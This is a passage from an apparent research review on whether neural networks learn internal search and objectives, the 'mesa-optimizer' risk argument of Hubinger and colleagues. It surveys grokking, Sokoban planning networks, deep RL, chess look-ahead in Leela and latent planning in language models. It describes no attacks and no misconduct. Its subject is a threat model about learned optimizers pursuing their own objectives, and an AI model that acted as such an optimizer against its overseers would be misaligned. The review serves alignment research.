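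### Disputes over the parameter norm

Researchers later disagreed about whether the norm causes grokking. In *When Data Falls Short* (2025), networks grokked modular arithmetic without weight decay and their norm ended higher than it started, so a falling norm can't be necessary for grokking. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) cites an earlier finding that the norm alone does not explain grokking, and that other measures, such as the number of near-zero activations, may track generalization better.

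Other experiments found that generalization was closely associated with the norm. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 20 training runs, of which 14 had a clear delay between memorizing and generalizing. In all 14, the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization. The paper conjectures that generalization begins once the norm has fallen to between 30% and 50% of its value at memorization. The speed of the norm's decline predicted how long grokking took, but its size at memorization did not. This association doesn't establish that the norm causes grokking, because stronger weight decay could speed up both the decline and the change of circuit.

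Manir and Rupa (2026), in *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, found that five networks of the same width all generalized at nearly the same norm, about 0.022 per parameter on average. A network half as wide generalized at 0.07. If there is a threshold norm, it changes with network size.

*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) calls the agreement on a norm threshold "purely observational". It also notes that some sparse networks, with most connections removed, generalize faster than dense networks with the same norm, so a low norm is not sufficient either.

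The evidence supports a modest version of the second step in the compression argument. With enough data and a penalty on the norm of the weights, training can replace a memorized solution with a general one, sometimes even without an explicit penalty. But the general solution in these experiments is not a search. The circuits researchers have found for modular addition combine periodic functions of the inputs and do not evaluate alternative answers. Nobody has shown in similar experiments that a penalty on the norm favours search over a set of good heuristics, which would test the argument more directly.

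### How network size affects memorizing

Neither the norm nor a lack of room to memorize fully explains how network size affects the competition. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained two-layer transformers of different widths on modular division. They first estimated that the networks could store about 0.785 bits of random information per parameter. With numbers from 0 to 112, half of all possible problems make a training set of 6,328 examples. Memorizing the answers takes about 43,000 bits, so a network should need about 55,000 parameters to do it.

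Networks slightly below the estimated size could solve both the training problems and new ones, as one would expect if a size limit encourages compression. But networks with well over 55,000 parameters also generalized immediately, without memorizing first. Only even larger networks showed the delay typical of grokking.

Song and Ye attribute this to speed. They measured how long each network took to memorize random answers containing the same amount of information, and found that the time depended mainly on the fraction of the network's capacity that the data would fill. Their fitted formula gives about 3,100 passes through the data when the fraction is a half, but only about 37 when it is a tenth. Larger networks also learned the general rule in fewer passes, but memorizing sped up more, so learning the rule was faster than memorizing only below a certain network size. Ranking the ten datasets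 by this crossover size gave almost the same order as ranking them by the size at which consistent grokking began, although grokking began in networks about a third smaller than predicted.

This is another reason larger networks may be slower to show general behaviour on a fixed dataset. They aren't necessarily less likely to learn the general rule eventually, since most of the larger networks that memorized first went on to generalize. In a size sweep that stops training early, this delay could look like a failure to generalize.

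### What changing only the size can test

A sweep that changes only network size uses the same weight decay setting in every run, but the effect of that setting may differ between runs, as the different norms in Manir and Rupa's networks suggest. Wurgaft and colleagues also found that the penalty on complexity fell as they widened their networks. A flat result could therefore mean that simplicity doesn't favour search, or that it does but the pressure towards simplicity weakened as the networks grew. It could also mean that training never reached a search procedure for simplicity to favour.

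The last possibility is the most likely for Saparov and colleagues' balanced graphs. Their networks got stuck at about the level of guessing, and guessing is a simpler program than search. The compression argument compares solutions that perform equally well, so it doesn't predict that a network will move from a simple, poor solution to a longer, better one. More pressure for simplicity might even keep the network guessing for longer. The failure of larger networks to learn more easily is therefore evidence about whether training can find search, but little evidence about whether search is the simplest good solution.

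The star-shaped graphs of Xu and colleagues are closer to what the argument describes, because their small transformer trained on a fixed set of 100,000 graphs and could memorize them. With two branches, the answers contain at most 100,000 bits. At Song and Ye's estimate of 0.785 bits per parameter, which may not carry over exactly, a network with 1.6 million parameters could store more than ten times that. Its size therefore put little pressure on it to compress the answers, and on this account a larger network would not be expected to do better. The runs that ended in memorization resemble the first phase of grokking. The capacity estimate doesn't show whether they would have generalized with much longer training or a different penalty.

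A direct test would keep the network's size fixed and vary the strength of weight decay, the number of training graphs and the length of training. A search procedure and a large collection of heuristics would both have to be able to fit the training graphs equally well. If networks switched to search above a certain number of graphs, and switched back to heuristics when trained further on fewer graphs, this would be good evidence that simplicity favours search there. The range of weight decay would need care, because in Manir and Rupa's experiments doubling it from its best value stopped the networks from learning even the training data.

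## Recurrence, great depth and written reasoning

Search also takes time, which is why Hubinger and colleagues expected networks that can save intermediate results to be more likely to become mesa-optimizers.

### Why steps in sequence matter

At a junction in a maze, a solver can't reject the left-hand passage until it has followed that passage to a dead end. Each step starts from the result of the previous one. A wider layer can follow more passages at once, but following any of them further takes more layers, a recurrent network that runs its layers repeatedly, or written text that a language model can read back.

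A search method that advances one square at a time needs a step for every square, whereas path-merging can double its range with each layer. A network with few layers can therefore search far, but only if it learns a method that needs few steps.

### A network that learned to play Sokoban

The best-studied case is a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push, for example into a corner, can make the level unsolvable. The levels in these experiments have four boxes and a playable area of eight by eight squares.

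In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained recurrent networks on Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. The networks learned from rewards alone, without a simulator for trying out moves. Guez and colleagues chose a flexible design with no built-in planning algorithm and relied on training to produce one.

Their best network has three recurrent layers and runs them three times before each move, so every move gets nine layers of computation in sequence. The network carries its activations over to the next move. The activations are laid out like the board, with a list of numbers for each square, and the same weights process every square. The network gets 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It loses 1 point for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every move.

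The network rivalled agents with an explicit model of the game. Making it wait at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7% (later papers differ on whether it waited for six steps or ten). Six steps of waiting add 54 sequential layers of computation without adding any parameters.

### Finding the plan and changing it

Extra time should help a network that plans, but it might also help one that uses complicated heuristics. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, therefore looked for plans inside a network of the same design. They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and used them to choose its actions.

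One kind of probe, trained on the activations for each square, predicted whether the player would later step onto the square and from which direction. A second kind, trained on the same activations, predicted whether a box would later leave the square and in which direction. Both did much better than probes given only the picture of the board. Together, the predictions for all the squares formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

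When the researchers made the network wait for five steps, the predicted routes became steadily more accurate. The routes seemed to grow forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some levels the network started with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. This is the main evidence that the network evaluates plans, and it comes from inspecting examples.

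The evidence that the plans control behaviour is stronger. Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route, where the network would normally take the short one. They changed the activations to mark the short route as unused and to point towards the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long route in 99% of levels, compared with 28% for changes of similar size in random directions. When the player had to push a box along the route, the figures were 81% and 4%.

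Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested another copy of the network on standard difficult levels. Their probe predicted over 90% of box movements 50 steps in advance. Changing the activations to redirect a box in one particular direction worked about half the time. In 82.5% of cases, at least one of the three alternative directions worked without an obvious blunder.

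They also noticed that the player sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though every move loses points. The circles mostly began in the first five steps of a level, when the plan was still poor, and the plan improved about 60% faster during them than at comparable moments. Forcing the network to wait six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. When Taufeeque and colleagues retrained the network with a waiting action that lost fewer points than moving, it replaced many of the circles with waiting, so it had apparently learned to give up points for more computing time.

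### How the network builds a route

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced much of the planning process to individual weights. Each of the three layers stores 32 numbers per square. A channel is the grid formed by one of these numbers across the board, so there are 96 channels. Of these, 59 store planned movements and are called path channels. A high value at a square in a "push right" channel means that a box on that square should go right.

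Suppose a box has to move two squares down and two squares right, with open floor all around. The network builds the route roughly as follows:

1. The layers that read the board activate "push down" and "push right" at the box. They also activate the squares next to the target from which a push would put the box on it.
2. Small sets of weights, which the paper calls plan-extension kernels, copy these activations to neighbouring squares. A "push down" activation spreads downwards from the box, while a "push right" activation spreads leftwards from the target.
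3. Other weights turn one direction into another, which lets a route go round a corner. They are weaker than the weights for straight lines, so routes turn mainly when they can't continue straight.
4. Walls and other obstacles add negative values, which stop a route from extending through them. The same kernels carry these values back along the route and can erase its last few steps, leaving room for an alternative.
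5. If two routes leave the box in different directions, the channels for those directions suppress each other until only the stronger one remains.

The last step can turn a small difference into a clear choice. In a simplified example, two channels start at 1.0 and 0.9, and each loses half of the other's value at every update. After three updates, the first is at about 0.29 and the second is below zero. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the connections that let the two directions suppress each other, in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

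Separate long-term channels hold movements for later. When two boxes need to cross the same square in different directions, the network can store the second movement without interfering with the first. Once the first box has passed, the second movement appears in a short-term channel.

To test whether the network depended on these stored plans, the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous step. The success rate fell by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 channels that did not store paths lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing the same number of randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

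The same understanding helped them get the network to plan longer routes. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues had found that the network could solve long zigzag levels up to 15 squares wide but failed at 16, however much extra computing time it had. The 2025 paper reports that multiplying the plan-extension weights by 1.4 stabilized longer routes and enabled the network to solve a 40 by 40 level. Computing time was therefore not the only limit on how far it could plan.

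### Whether this is a mesa-optimizer

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. The 2019 definition requires both search and an explicitly represented objective, and the network fits the search part well. Without being programmed to, it holds competing partial routes, removes those that run into obstacles, and settles on one.

The objective is harder to locate. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the path channels to a value function, which estimates how much reward an action will lead to. Positive activation spreads back from the targets and negative activation from the obstacles, and the network takes the direction with the stronger activation. But the strength of a route's activation does not measure its length, although every move loses points. The network usually takes the shorter route because it connects to the target sooner, and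 the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes. It also chooses "down" over "right" when two routes are otherwise equal.

So part of the objective is in the activations, and part is in how quickly the weights extend a route. Whether this counts as explicit representation is debatable. The network compares options by something related to reward, which is more than the path-finding transformers were shown to do. But it settles conflicts one square at a time instead of scoring complete plans.

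The 2024 paper had reached the opposite conclusion, with low confidence. It defined search as choosing the highest-valued of several plans. A probe could not find a value for each plan, and the network's thinking time didn't match the number of positions that the standard search algorithm A* explored. The later work found competing routes and a mechanism for choosing between them, but not a value for each whole plan. I would call the network a mesa-optimizer in a loose sense and a borderline case under the stricter definition.

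The network is small, with 1.29 million parameters. That is fewer than the transformer of Xu and colleagues that could not learn four steps on star-shaped graphs, and about 2% as many as the largest path-finding transformer of Saparov and colleagues. Learned planning evidently doesn't require a large network. But a positive result at one size is not evidence that planning becomes more common as networks grow.

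It also doesn't isolate the effect of memory. The points for each box reward partial progress, which may make planning easier to learn, and the 900,000 training levels vary in difficulty. The same weights process every square, so a rule learned in one part of the board also works elsewhere. Bush and colleagues and the 2024 paper both report internal plans in a ResNet, a network that plays Sokoban without carrying activations from one move to the next. The erasure experiment shows that memory matters a great deal to the recurrent network, but some planning is possible without it.

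### Networks with a thousand layers

Extra layers can provide more sequential steps without recurrence. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained simulated robots to reach goals the researchers specified, without rewards or demonstrations. Most networks for such tasks have two to five layers. Wang and colleagues increased the depth from four layers to 64, and to 1,024 on the hardest tasks.

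The method, contrastive reinforcement learning, trains one set of networks to estimate how well an action leads towards a goal. These networks convert a situation and action into one list of numbers and a goal into another. Training brings the two lists closer together when the goal is a state the robot later reached, and pushes them apart when the goal comes from a different attempt. A separate network learns to choose actions whose lists are close to the goal's.

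Deeper networks did two to five times better than four-layer networks at moving objects, over 20 times better in some long mazes and over 50 times better in some tasks with a humanoid robot. The improvements often came in jumps, at eight layers in one maze and 64 in another. With four layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the goal, but with 16 it walked upright. At 256 layers it found ways to get over a wall that had stopped it at 64. Performance in this maze was still improving at 1,024 layers, although training became unstable and the researchers had to limit the network that chose actions to 512 layers.

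In all three environments where both were tried, doubling the depth from four layers to eight helped more than widening each layer from 256 units to 2,048. The wide network has about 35 million parameters, while even a 32-layer network of the original width has only about 2 million. This is evidence against treating parameter count as the main measure of capacity, and it may help explain why widening Saparov and colleagues' transformers did so little.

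Two results suggest that deeper networks take better account of routes. In a maze where the robot first has to move away from the goal, a four-layer network gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even those behind a wall. The values in a 64-layer network followed the shape of the maze. In another test, networks trained only on starts and goals up to three units apart were tested on goals up to six units away. Four-layer networks reached only the nearest goal, while 64-layer networks sometimes reached the furthest, as if they had joined several short routes together.

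Neither result establishes that the networks search. A network that trains in a single maze can learn the distances between places and store them in its parameters, much as Roy and Saparov's networks may have stored the coordinates of a grid. It could then choose each action by comparing distances, without constructing a route. The jumps don't establish search either, because walking upright is a new skill but not a search procedure. The evidence consists of behaviour and learned distances, and includes none of the tests for internal plans that researchers applied to the Sokoban network.

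The benefit of depth also depended on how the networks were trained. To separate the quality of the data from the ability to learn from it, Wang and colleagues trained a deep and a shallow network on experience collected by a third network. The deep network did better than the shallow one when the collector was deep, but both did badly when the collector was shallow. Depth helped little when training used a fixed dataset, and several other reinforcement learning methods gained nothing from added depth or got worse.

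Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues (2026) report in *Survival Reinforcement Learning* that the contrastive method still struggles with long routes. They instead trained networks to predict when a robot will reach a goal and stay there. With 32 layers, their method did two to eight times better on stable, long-distance movement than contrastive networks with up to 64 layers. More sequential steps are evidently useful, but the training signal determines what a network does with them.

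### When researchers build the planning in

Still deeper networks can be designed to plan. *Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a network in which each layer performs one round of value iteration, a standard planning method. In a simple version for mazes, the exit has a value of 1 and every other square repeatedly takes 0.9 times the highest value among its open neighbours. After one round, the squares beside the exit have a value of 0.9, and after two, the next squares have 0.81. Once the values reach the start, moving to the highest-valued open neighbour at each step leads to the exit.

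Values spread only a short distance in each round, so long routes need many layers. The network with 5,000 layers could handle routes of up to 1,800 steps in 100-by-100 mazes. The original design succeeded in well under 40% of mazes that size.

Training used examples labelled with the correct actions, plus an extra error measure. If a route took 40 steps, the network had to give the right answer at selected layers from the 40th onwards, not only at the last. Short routes could therefore train the early layers directly. A mixture of easy and hard graphs may help a transformer discover a long procedure in a similar way.

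The 5,000-layer network shows what a planning algorithm can do with enough steps, but it isn't evidence that ordinary training discovers one. The Sokoban network is more informative because it also spreads activation outwards from its targets, but had to learn to do so.

### Searching in written text

Language models get their extra steps by writing. In the small graph from Saparov and colleagues, the start is 8 and the goal is 6. A model might write that 8 leads to 4, that 4 leads to 1, and that 1 is a dead end. It might then return to 8, try 3 and find that 3 leads to 6. The text as a whole records a search that checks two options and chooses between them based on the results, but each forward pass only has to read the relevant text and look up an edge.

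Written text carries less information from one step to the next than a recurrent network's memory does. The Sokoban network carries all its stored activations into the next step. In a transformer, the computation at later tokens can use the activations of earlier ones, but each layer receives information only from the layers below it. A calculation with more steps than the model has layers therefore has to pass through the written tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token carries less than 17 bits. However, the model can write thousands of tokens, and people can read them.

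Reinforcement learning can encourage a model to use this memory. Developers let the model reason at length and reward it for a correct final answer, without specifying how it should reason. DeepSeek-R1, a language model that learned to reason mainly in this way, corrects itself as it writes. Bush and colleagues compare its "aha moments" with the Sokoban network's revised plans. The 2026 theoretical work on tree exploration proved that a simplified transformer could learn depth-first search from rewards, which also makes it plausible that such training can produce search across many steps.

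Training on final answers is easier when the model can already do most of the individual steps. If it gets each written step right 90% of the time, it will complete a ten-step solution in about 35% of attempts, which is often enough for rewards to strengthen the whole sequence. If the model had to do the same ten steps inside one forward pass, it could face the same all-or-nothing problem as in Xu and colleagues' star-shaped graphs.

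Language models also have examples of search to copy, since human writing contains many failed attempts and changes of mind. Hubinger and colleagues anticipated something like this when they suggested that predicting human behaviour might require a process similar to human judgement, and that a system able to reason about optimization could reuse the same machinery to optimize. Models may therefore search in written reasoning more because they learned from human text than because search is simple.

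Text that looks like a search is weaker evidence of search than the experiments on the Sokoban network. A model might already favour an answer and write out alternatives that don't affect its choice. One could test this by editing the text partway through, for example by changing "this route is a dead end" to "this route reaches the goal", and letting the model continue. If it switches to that route, its choice depends on the written evaluation. It would also help to know whether the model abandons bad options more often than good ones, because listing options and dropping them at random isn't much of a search.

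### Whether written search fulfils the prediction

If the edits changed the answer in the expected way, written reasoning would fit the 2019 prediction about memory quite well. The model can save intermediate results, which gives it more time, and it uses that time to search. Even if the search takes place in the text and not inside the network, the network produces every step and reads the results back, so it seems reasonable to treat the text as part of the system's working state, like the activations of a recurrent network. Developers supply the loop that feeds the text back, but they do not program the method for choosing and checking options.

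The objective of a written search is again less clear, because the goal often comes from the prompt, as it does in the path-finding tasks. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues considered it an open question whether modern AI agents, which appear to reason, internally optimize for a goal.

Written search also reduces the training pressure to search inside the forward pass, because a model that can write out ten easy steps gains less from learning to do all ten internally. The failure of small transformers to search in one pass is therefore weaker evidence about language models that reason in text, because those models may never need to search that way.

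That pressure can return if developers limit the length of written reasoning or penalize long answers to save time and money. By gradually removing written steps, Xu and colleagues moved some of the work into the model's activations, though only for short paths. The model also has to decide what to write next, and it may use a heuristic or internal look-ahead to do so. The Sokoban network waited more when waiting was penalized less than walking in circles. Language models may likewise divide their search between text and activations according to how heavily training penalizes each.

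## Telling search from heuristics in chess and language models

Hubinger and colleagues thought that a plain network trained by reinforcement learning would plausibly have to learn something like tree search to play chess well. Tree search works through a player's possible moves, the opponent's replies and so on, then picks the move with the best outcome. They also mentioned TreeQN, a network designed to run a tree search over its activations, and suggested that a sufficiently expressive network without this design could learn a similar algorithm.

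Networks now play very strong chess without a built-in tree search. It is hard to tell whether they learned to search or only acquired very good heuristics, and people who tested the same network in different ways have reached different answers.

### Strong chess without a built-in tree search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained transformers to imitate the evaluations of Stockfish 16, a chess program that searches through many lines of play. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which gave 15.3 billion training examples. To play, a program runs the transformer once for each legal move and picks the move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

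The largest transformer, with 270 million parameters, reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. AlphaZero, which combines a network with tree search, solved 95.6%, but only 56.1% when it used its move-choosing network without search. The transformer can't have memorized most of the puzzles, because only 1.3% of the starting positions were in its training data.

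Puzzle accuracy rose from 88.9% with 9 million parameters to 94.5% with 136 million. In smaller experiments, networks with 7 million or more parameters began to overfit when they trained on only 10,000 games, but not with 100,000. Accuracy rose less regularly with depth. With the parameter count fixed, it was 55% with two layers, 41% with four, 80% with eight, 81% with 16 and 80% with 32. These results are weak evidence about whether each extra layer let the network look further ahead. If it did, 32 layers might be expected to do better than 16, but the deeper networks were also narrower, and the dip at four layers suggests that training was uneven.

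Results from Ruoss and colleagues support the conclusion that a transformer can approximate the output of Stockfish's search-based algorithm. The researchers make the stronger claim that large transformers can learn an approximate version of the algorithm itself, but a transformer could approximate the output either by searching or by recognizing features of a position that usually go with winning. Comparing the legal moves at the end is a form of search, but the programmers wrote that step.

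The transformer also has trouble finishing games it is winning. In one game, it chose a forced checkmate in five moves over one in three. Ruoss and colleagues had recorded every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, so training did not teach the network to prefer the shorter one. The choice therefore need not reflect a failure to plan.

### Future moves inside Leela's network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the activations of Leela Chess Zero to find out how its network chooses moves. Leela normally combines a network with tree search, but they removed the search and studied only the network that proposes moves, a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It chooses each move in one forward pass and has a Lichess rating above 2600.

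The 2019 argument leads to mixed predictions about this network. Leela's built-in search reduces the network's need to learn its own. But the network was trained to predict which moves an earlier version's tree search preferred, so an internal search could have helped it.

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to the square g6, where a black pawn has to capture it. White's rook then moves to h4 and gives checkmate. The rook move is the third, counting each player's turn as one move. A network that looks ahead should use information about h4 when it chooses the knight move, which is what Jenner and colleagues were looking for.

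They expected look-ahead to matter only in difficult positions, so from 900,000 Lichess puzzles they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a smaller, weaker version of it did not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that strongly affected Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network's. They then used activation patching, running Leela on the original position while replacing the activations for one square in one layer with those from the changed position.

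Replacing the activations for the third move's destination square had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, the average effect would lower the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. The most influential other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's destination, had an average effect that would lower it from 50% to only 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found parts of the network that might carry out the look-ahead. One attention head in layer 12 often moves information from the third move's destination to the first move's. When they cut this connection, one of about 1.5 million attention weights, the probability of the correct move fell by at least the equivalent of a drop from 50% to 18% in over a tenth of puzzles. Other heads link squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In puzzles with longer solutions, they blocked the heads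 for the piece making the third move from passing on information from that move's destination. The effect was at least as large in 60% of these puzzles, whereas blocking the heads for other pieces did little.

Finally, a probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

Jenner and colleagues used puzzles with one clearly best line of play and did not test whether Leela compares that line with others. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Erik Jenner explains why they claim look-ahead and not search. A network could look ahead along just one promising line and, if it turned out badly, fall back on a move that usually seems safe. He strongly suspected that Leela sometimes compares lines, but had only anecdotal evidence.

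### Look-ahead or patterns that span several moves

In the discussion under Jenner's post, the commenter p.b. argued that the results do not even establish look-ahead. Leela might have learned patterns that span several moves, such as that a knight move to g6 often wins when the black king is on h8, White controls the king's escape square and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, the network would learn exceptions, such as when a black bishop can drop back and block the check. Applying the pattern would require information about whether the rook can use h4, so interfering with that square would also hurt a network that relied on such patterns instead of look-ahead.

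On this view, look-ahead and pattern recognition generalize differently. A network that plays through the moves could detect the blocking bishop even if no training game contained one, but a learned pattern would miss it. Jenner replied that there are many steps between the two. A network might generalize from one rook mate to all rook mates along the same file, then to those on any file, then to mates by other pieces. He guessed that Leela was somewhere in the middle. p.b. answered that the objection holds without a sharp boundary, as long as some kind of pattern recognition would produce the same experimental results.

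p.b. then tested the network on chess compositions, which people design to have surprising solutions and which look unlike ordinary games. After filtering, 1,895 puzzles with a single winning move remained, and the network chose the right first move in just over half of them. Most were forced mates in fewer than ten moves. A player who works out the moves should find longer mates harder, but the network solved them more often than short ones.

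Leela's network also estimates its chances of winning. If the network chose the first move because it had found the mate, this estimate should be close to 100%, but it averaged about 40% for the mates the network solved, whatever their length, and about 30% for those it failed to solve. When White had far fewer pieces than Black, the average fell to zero, even in puzzles where the network had chosen the winning move. p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation could not explain a substantial part of the network's strength, though it might occasionally contribute.

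The result about length is less convincing than it looks. p.b. suggested that short compositions have more surprising first moves because the composer has fewer later moves in which to put the surprise. If so, the test confounds length with surprise and does not isolate how far the network has to look. The winning estimates are better evidence, and they suggest that the network rarely follows a line all the way to mate, although it could still use a move two turns ahead without evaluating the line as winning.

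Jenner objected to the choice of puzzles. He suspected that many were so hard that the network had found the first move partly by luck, because the move looked natural for other reasons. His team had excluded puzzles that the weaker network solved, so a correct answer was better evidence that Leela had found the hidden tactic. p.b. had considered the same filter but expected people to complain instead that it selected puzzles transformers are bad at and then showed that a larger transformer was bad at them too.

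Jenner and p.b. agreed on more than their conclusions suggest. Jenner thought it quite plausible that look-ahead explains only a small part of Leela's strength, and he expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. His team kept only 2.5% of the puzzles they started with, and the mechanisms they found seemed much less common in random positions. Both results can be right, because Jenner and colleagues selected the positions where look-ahead was most likely to matter, while p.b. used compositions that may have been too hard for any look-ahead the network has.

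### Longer lines and alternative moves

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the experiments on Leela's network to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth turns, counting the current one. The destination of the fifth move had a clear effect in some kinds of puzzle and almost none in others. A probe predicted the seventh move's destination better than a probe on a random network did, but not at all accurately.

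Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The layer 12 attention head that Jenner and colleagues found seems to respond to a particular pattern, in which the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player's next move goes elsewhere. It appears to respond similarly whether this happens on the first three moves or later in the line. This is some evidence that the network reuses a mechanism at different points in time, which is more general than memorizing a sequence. But the same head mattered more in puzzles that end in checkmate, while another head mattered more in those that don't. The network therefore seems to have several specialized mechanisms rather than one general procedure.

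Cruz also tested whether Leela compares alternative lines, a question Jenner and colleagues had left open, using 609 puzzles that each had two roughly equally good lines. Leela gave the first move of each line a probability of about a half. Interfering with the third move of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely.

Part of this effect is automatic because the probabilities must add up to one, so if interference lowers one move's probability, another's has to rise. But the result also suggests that Leela's score for each first move depends on a later move in the same line. Choosing the first move with the higher score is then something close to a very small search. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network with a separate multi-move pattern for each line would respond in much the same way.

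### Correct moves that disappear

A wrong move by Leela does not prove that the network failed to look ahead. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, worked out which move Leela would choose if each successive layer were its last. In many puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. They call these forgotten puzzles and collected 8,648 of them. Nearly half of the solutions end in checkmate.

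When Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier experiments on these puzzles, they found the same signs of look-ahead. The third move's destination still affected the probability of the correct move, and a probe could identify that destination. But the network's preference for safe play grew in the later layers. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68% the network replaced it with a quiet move. When the researchers altered the activations to counteract this preference, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

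They conclude that learned preferences for safety override solutions that look-ahead had found. The intervention makes this plausible, but most of the correct moves were checks or captures, so making the network more aggressive would favour many of them even without look-ahead. Intermediate layers also tend to favour captures and checks, and may sometimes find the right move for that reason alone. The repeated look-ahead experiments make it less likely that luck explains all the forgotten puzzles, but they do not show how many solutions came from look-ahead.

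In 97% of the forgotten puzzles, Leela's network gave a higher chance of winning to the position after the correct move than to the one after the move it chose. A program that tried both moves and compared these estimates would almost always have corrected the mistake. The network could not make that comparison directly, because each estimate came from a separate forward pass on a new position. Its score for how good a position is resembles an objective, but the network does not reliably choose the move that leads to the higher score.

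This makes it hard to call the network an optimizer in the 2019 sense. It contains some look-ahead and an estimate of the chance of winning, but nobody has shown that it uses the estimate to choose between lines. Jenner thought any search in Leela would be specific to chess and mixed with many heuristics. He did not expect a compact representation of the goal of winning.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

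In chess, researchers know the best continuation and can look for signs of it in the model. An ordinary sentence has many good continuations, so *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) looks for cases in which a later word determines an earlier one. One prompt is "Someone who handles financial records is", which continues naturally with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model needs some information about the noun before writing it.

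They say that a model engages in latent planning only if it has an internal representation of a later word or concept that meets two causal conditions:

- *Forward planning:* the representation causes the model to write that word or concept later on.
- *Backward planning:* the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

Suppose a model completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin". A representation of Austin may already be active at "Texas" and cause the model to write "Austin" later. That would be forward planning only, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called. When a model plans to write "accountant", the planned noun also affects the word before it, because the model has to choose "an" instead of "a".

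Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. All five usually wrote "a" where it was correct, but the two smallest always wrote "a", even where "an" was correct. Accuracy on "an" rose with size and exceeded 80% only in the 14-billion-parameter model. In a second task, the correct continuation of "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" was "is 1". Some smaller models got the number right but wrote "there are 1 dog", so their mistake wasn't in the arithmetic.

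Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a layer's calculation into features, each ideally active for a single concept. They found features for "accountant" that were active before the model chose the article and that activated other features favouring "an". Removing the planning features made models that had chosen correctly less likely to write "an". Multiplying them by five corrected many errors, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which suggests that these models had part of the mechanism but its effect was too weak.

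Hanna and Ameisen tested a simpler explanation, that the feature for "accountant" directly raises the score of "an", by changing the planning features while holding the model's other features fixed. The effect became much weaker, so the influence depends heavily on intermediate features. This supports the chain from the planned noun to the article, but it doesn't show that the model considered "a bookkeeper" and rejected it. The model could recall the most likely noun from the description and adjust the article to fit, without comparing alternatives.

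### Rhymes that models do not prepare for

Rhyming couplets give a model more room to plan, because it can aim for a rhyme from the start of the second line. In earlier work on the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found a representation of "rabbit" that controlled the rhyme with "grab it" and influenced the words before the rhyme.

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in Qwen-3. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed about 60% of couplets properly, but it usually showed little sign of a plan when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, certain features made it attend to the end of the first line and retrieve the sound to rhyme with. This method is effective for rhyming, but it doesn't prepare the line for a particular final word.

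They then altered the features at the end of the first line to favour a different rhyme. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of couplets, which is evidence of forward planning. The words before the rhyme changed too, but the changes did not clearly help lead to the new rhyme. With the same alteration in place, the models were about as likely to reach it after their original words as after the changed ones.

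The models showed signs of planning over shorter distances. In some couplets, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened them in the middle of simple stories, the models sometimes wrote a whole phrase that led up to the word, and the larger models did so more often.

They suggest that models are late to learn planning because backward planning is demanding and each task needs its own mechanism. Teacher forcing, which gave Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding networks their shortcut, also reduces the pressure to plan, because the training text supplies "an" even if the model fails to predict it. Reinforcement learning might increase that pressure, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

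This result modestly supports the 2019 argument on capacity. Within one model family, larger models had more effective planning mechanisms, and forward planning improved before backward planning. But the models learned separate mechanisms for articles and rhymes, with no sign of one general procedure for reaching a chosen word, and the clearest success involved planning only one word ahead.

### Information that models store without using

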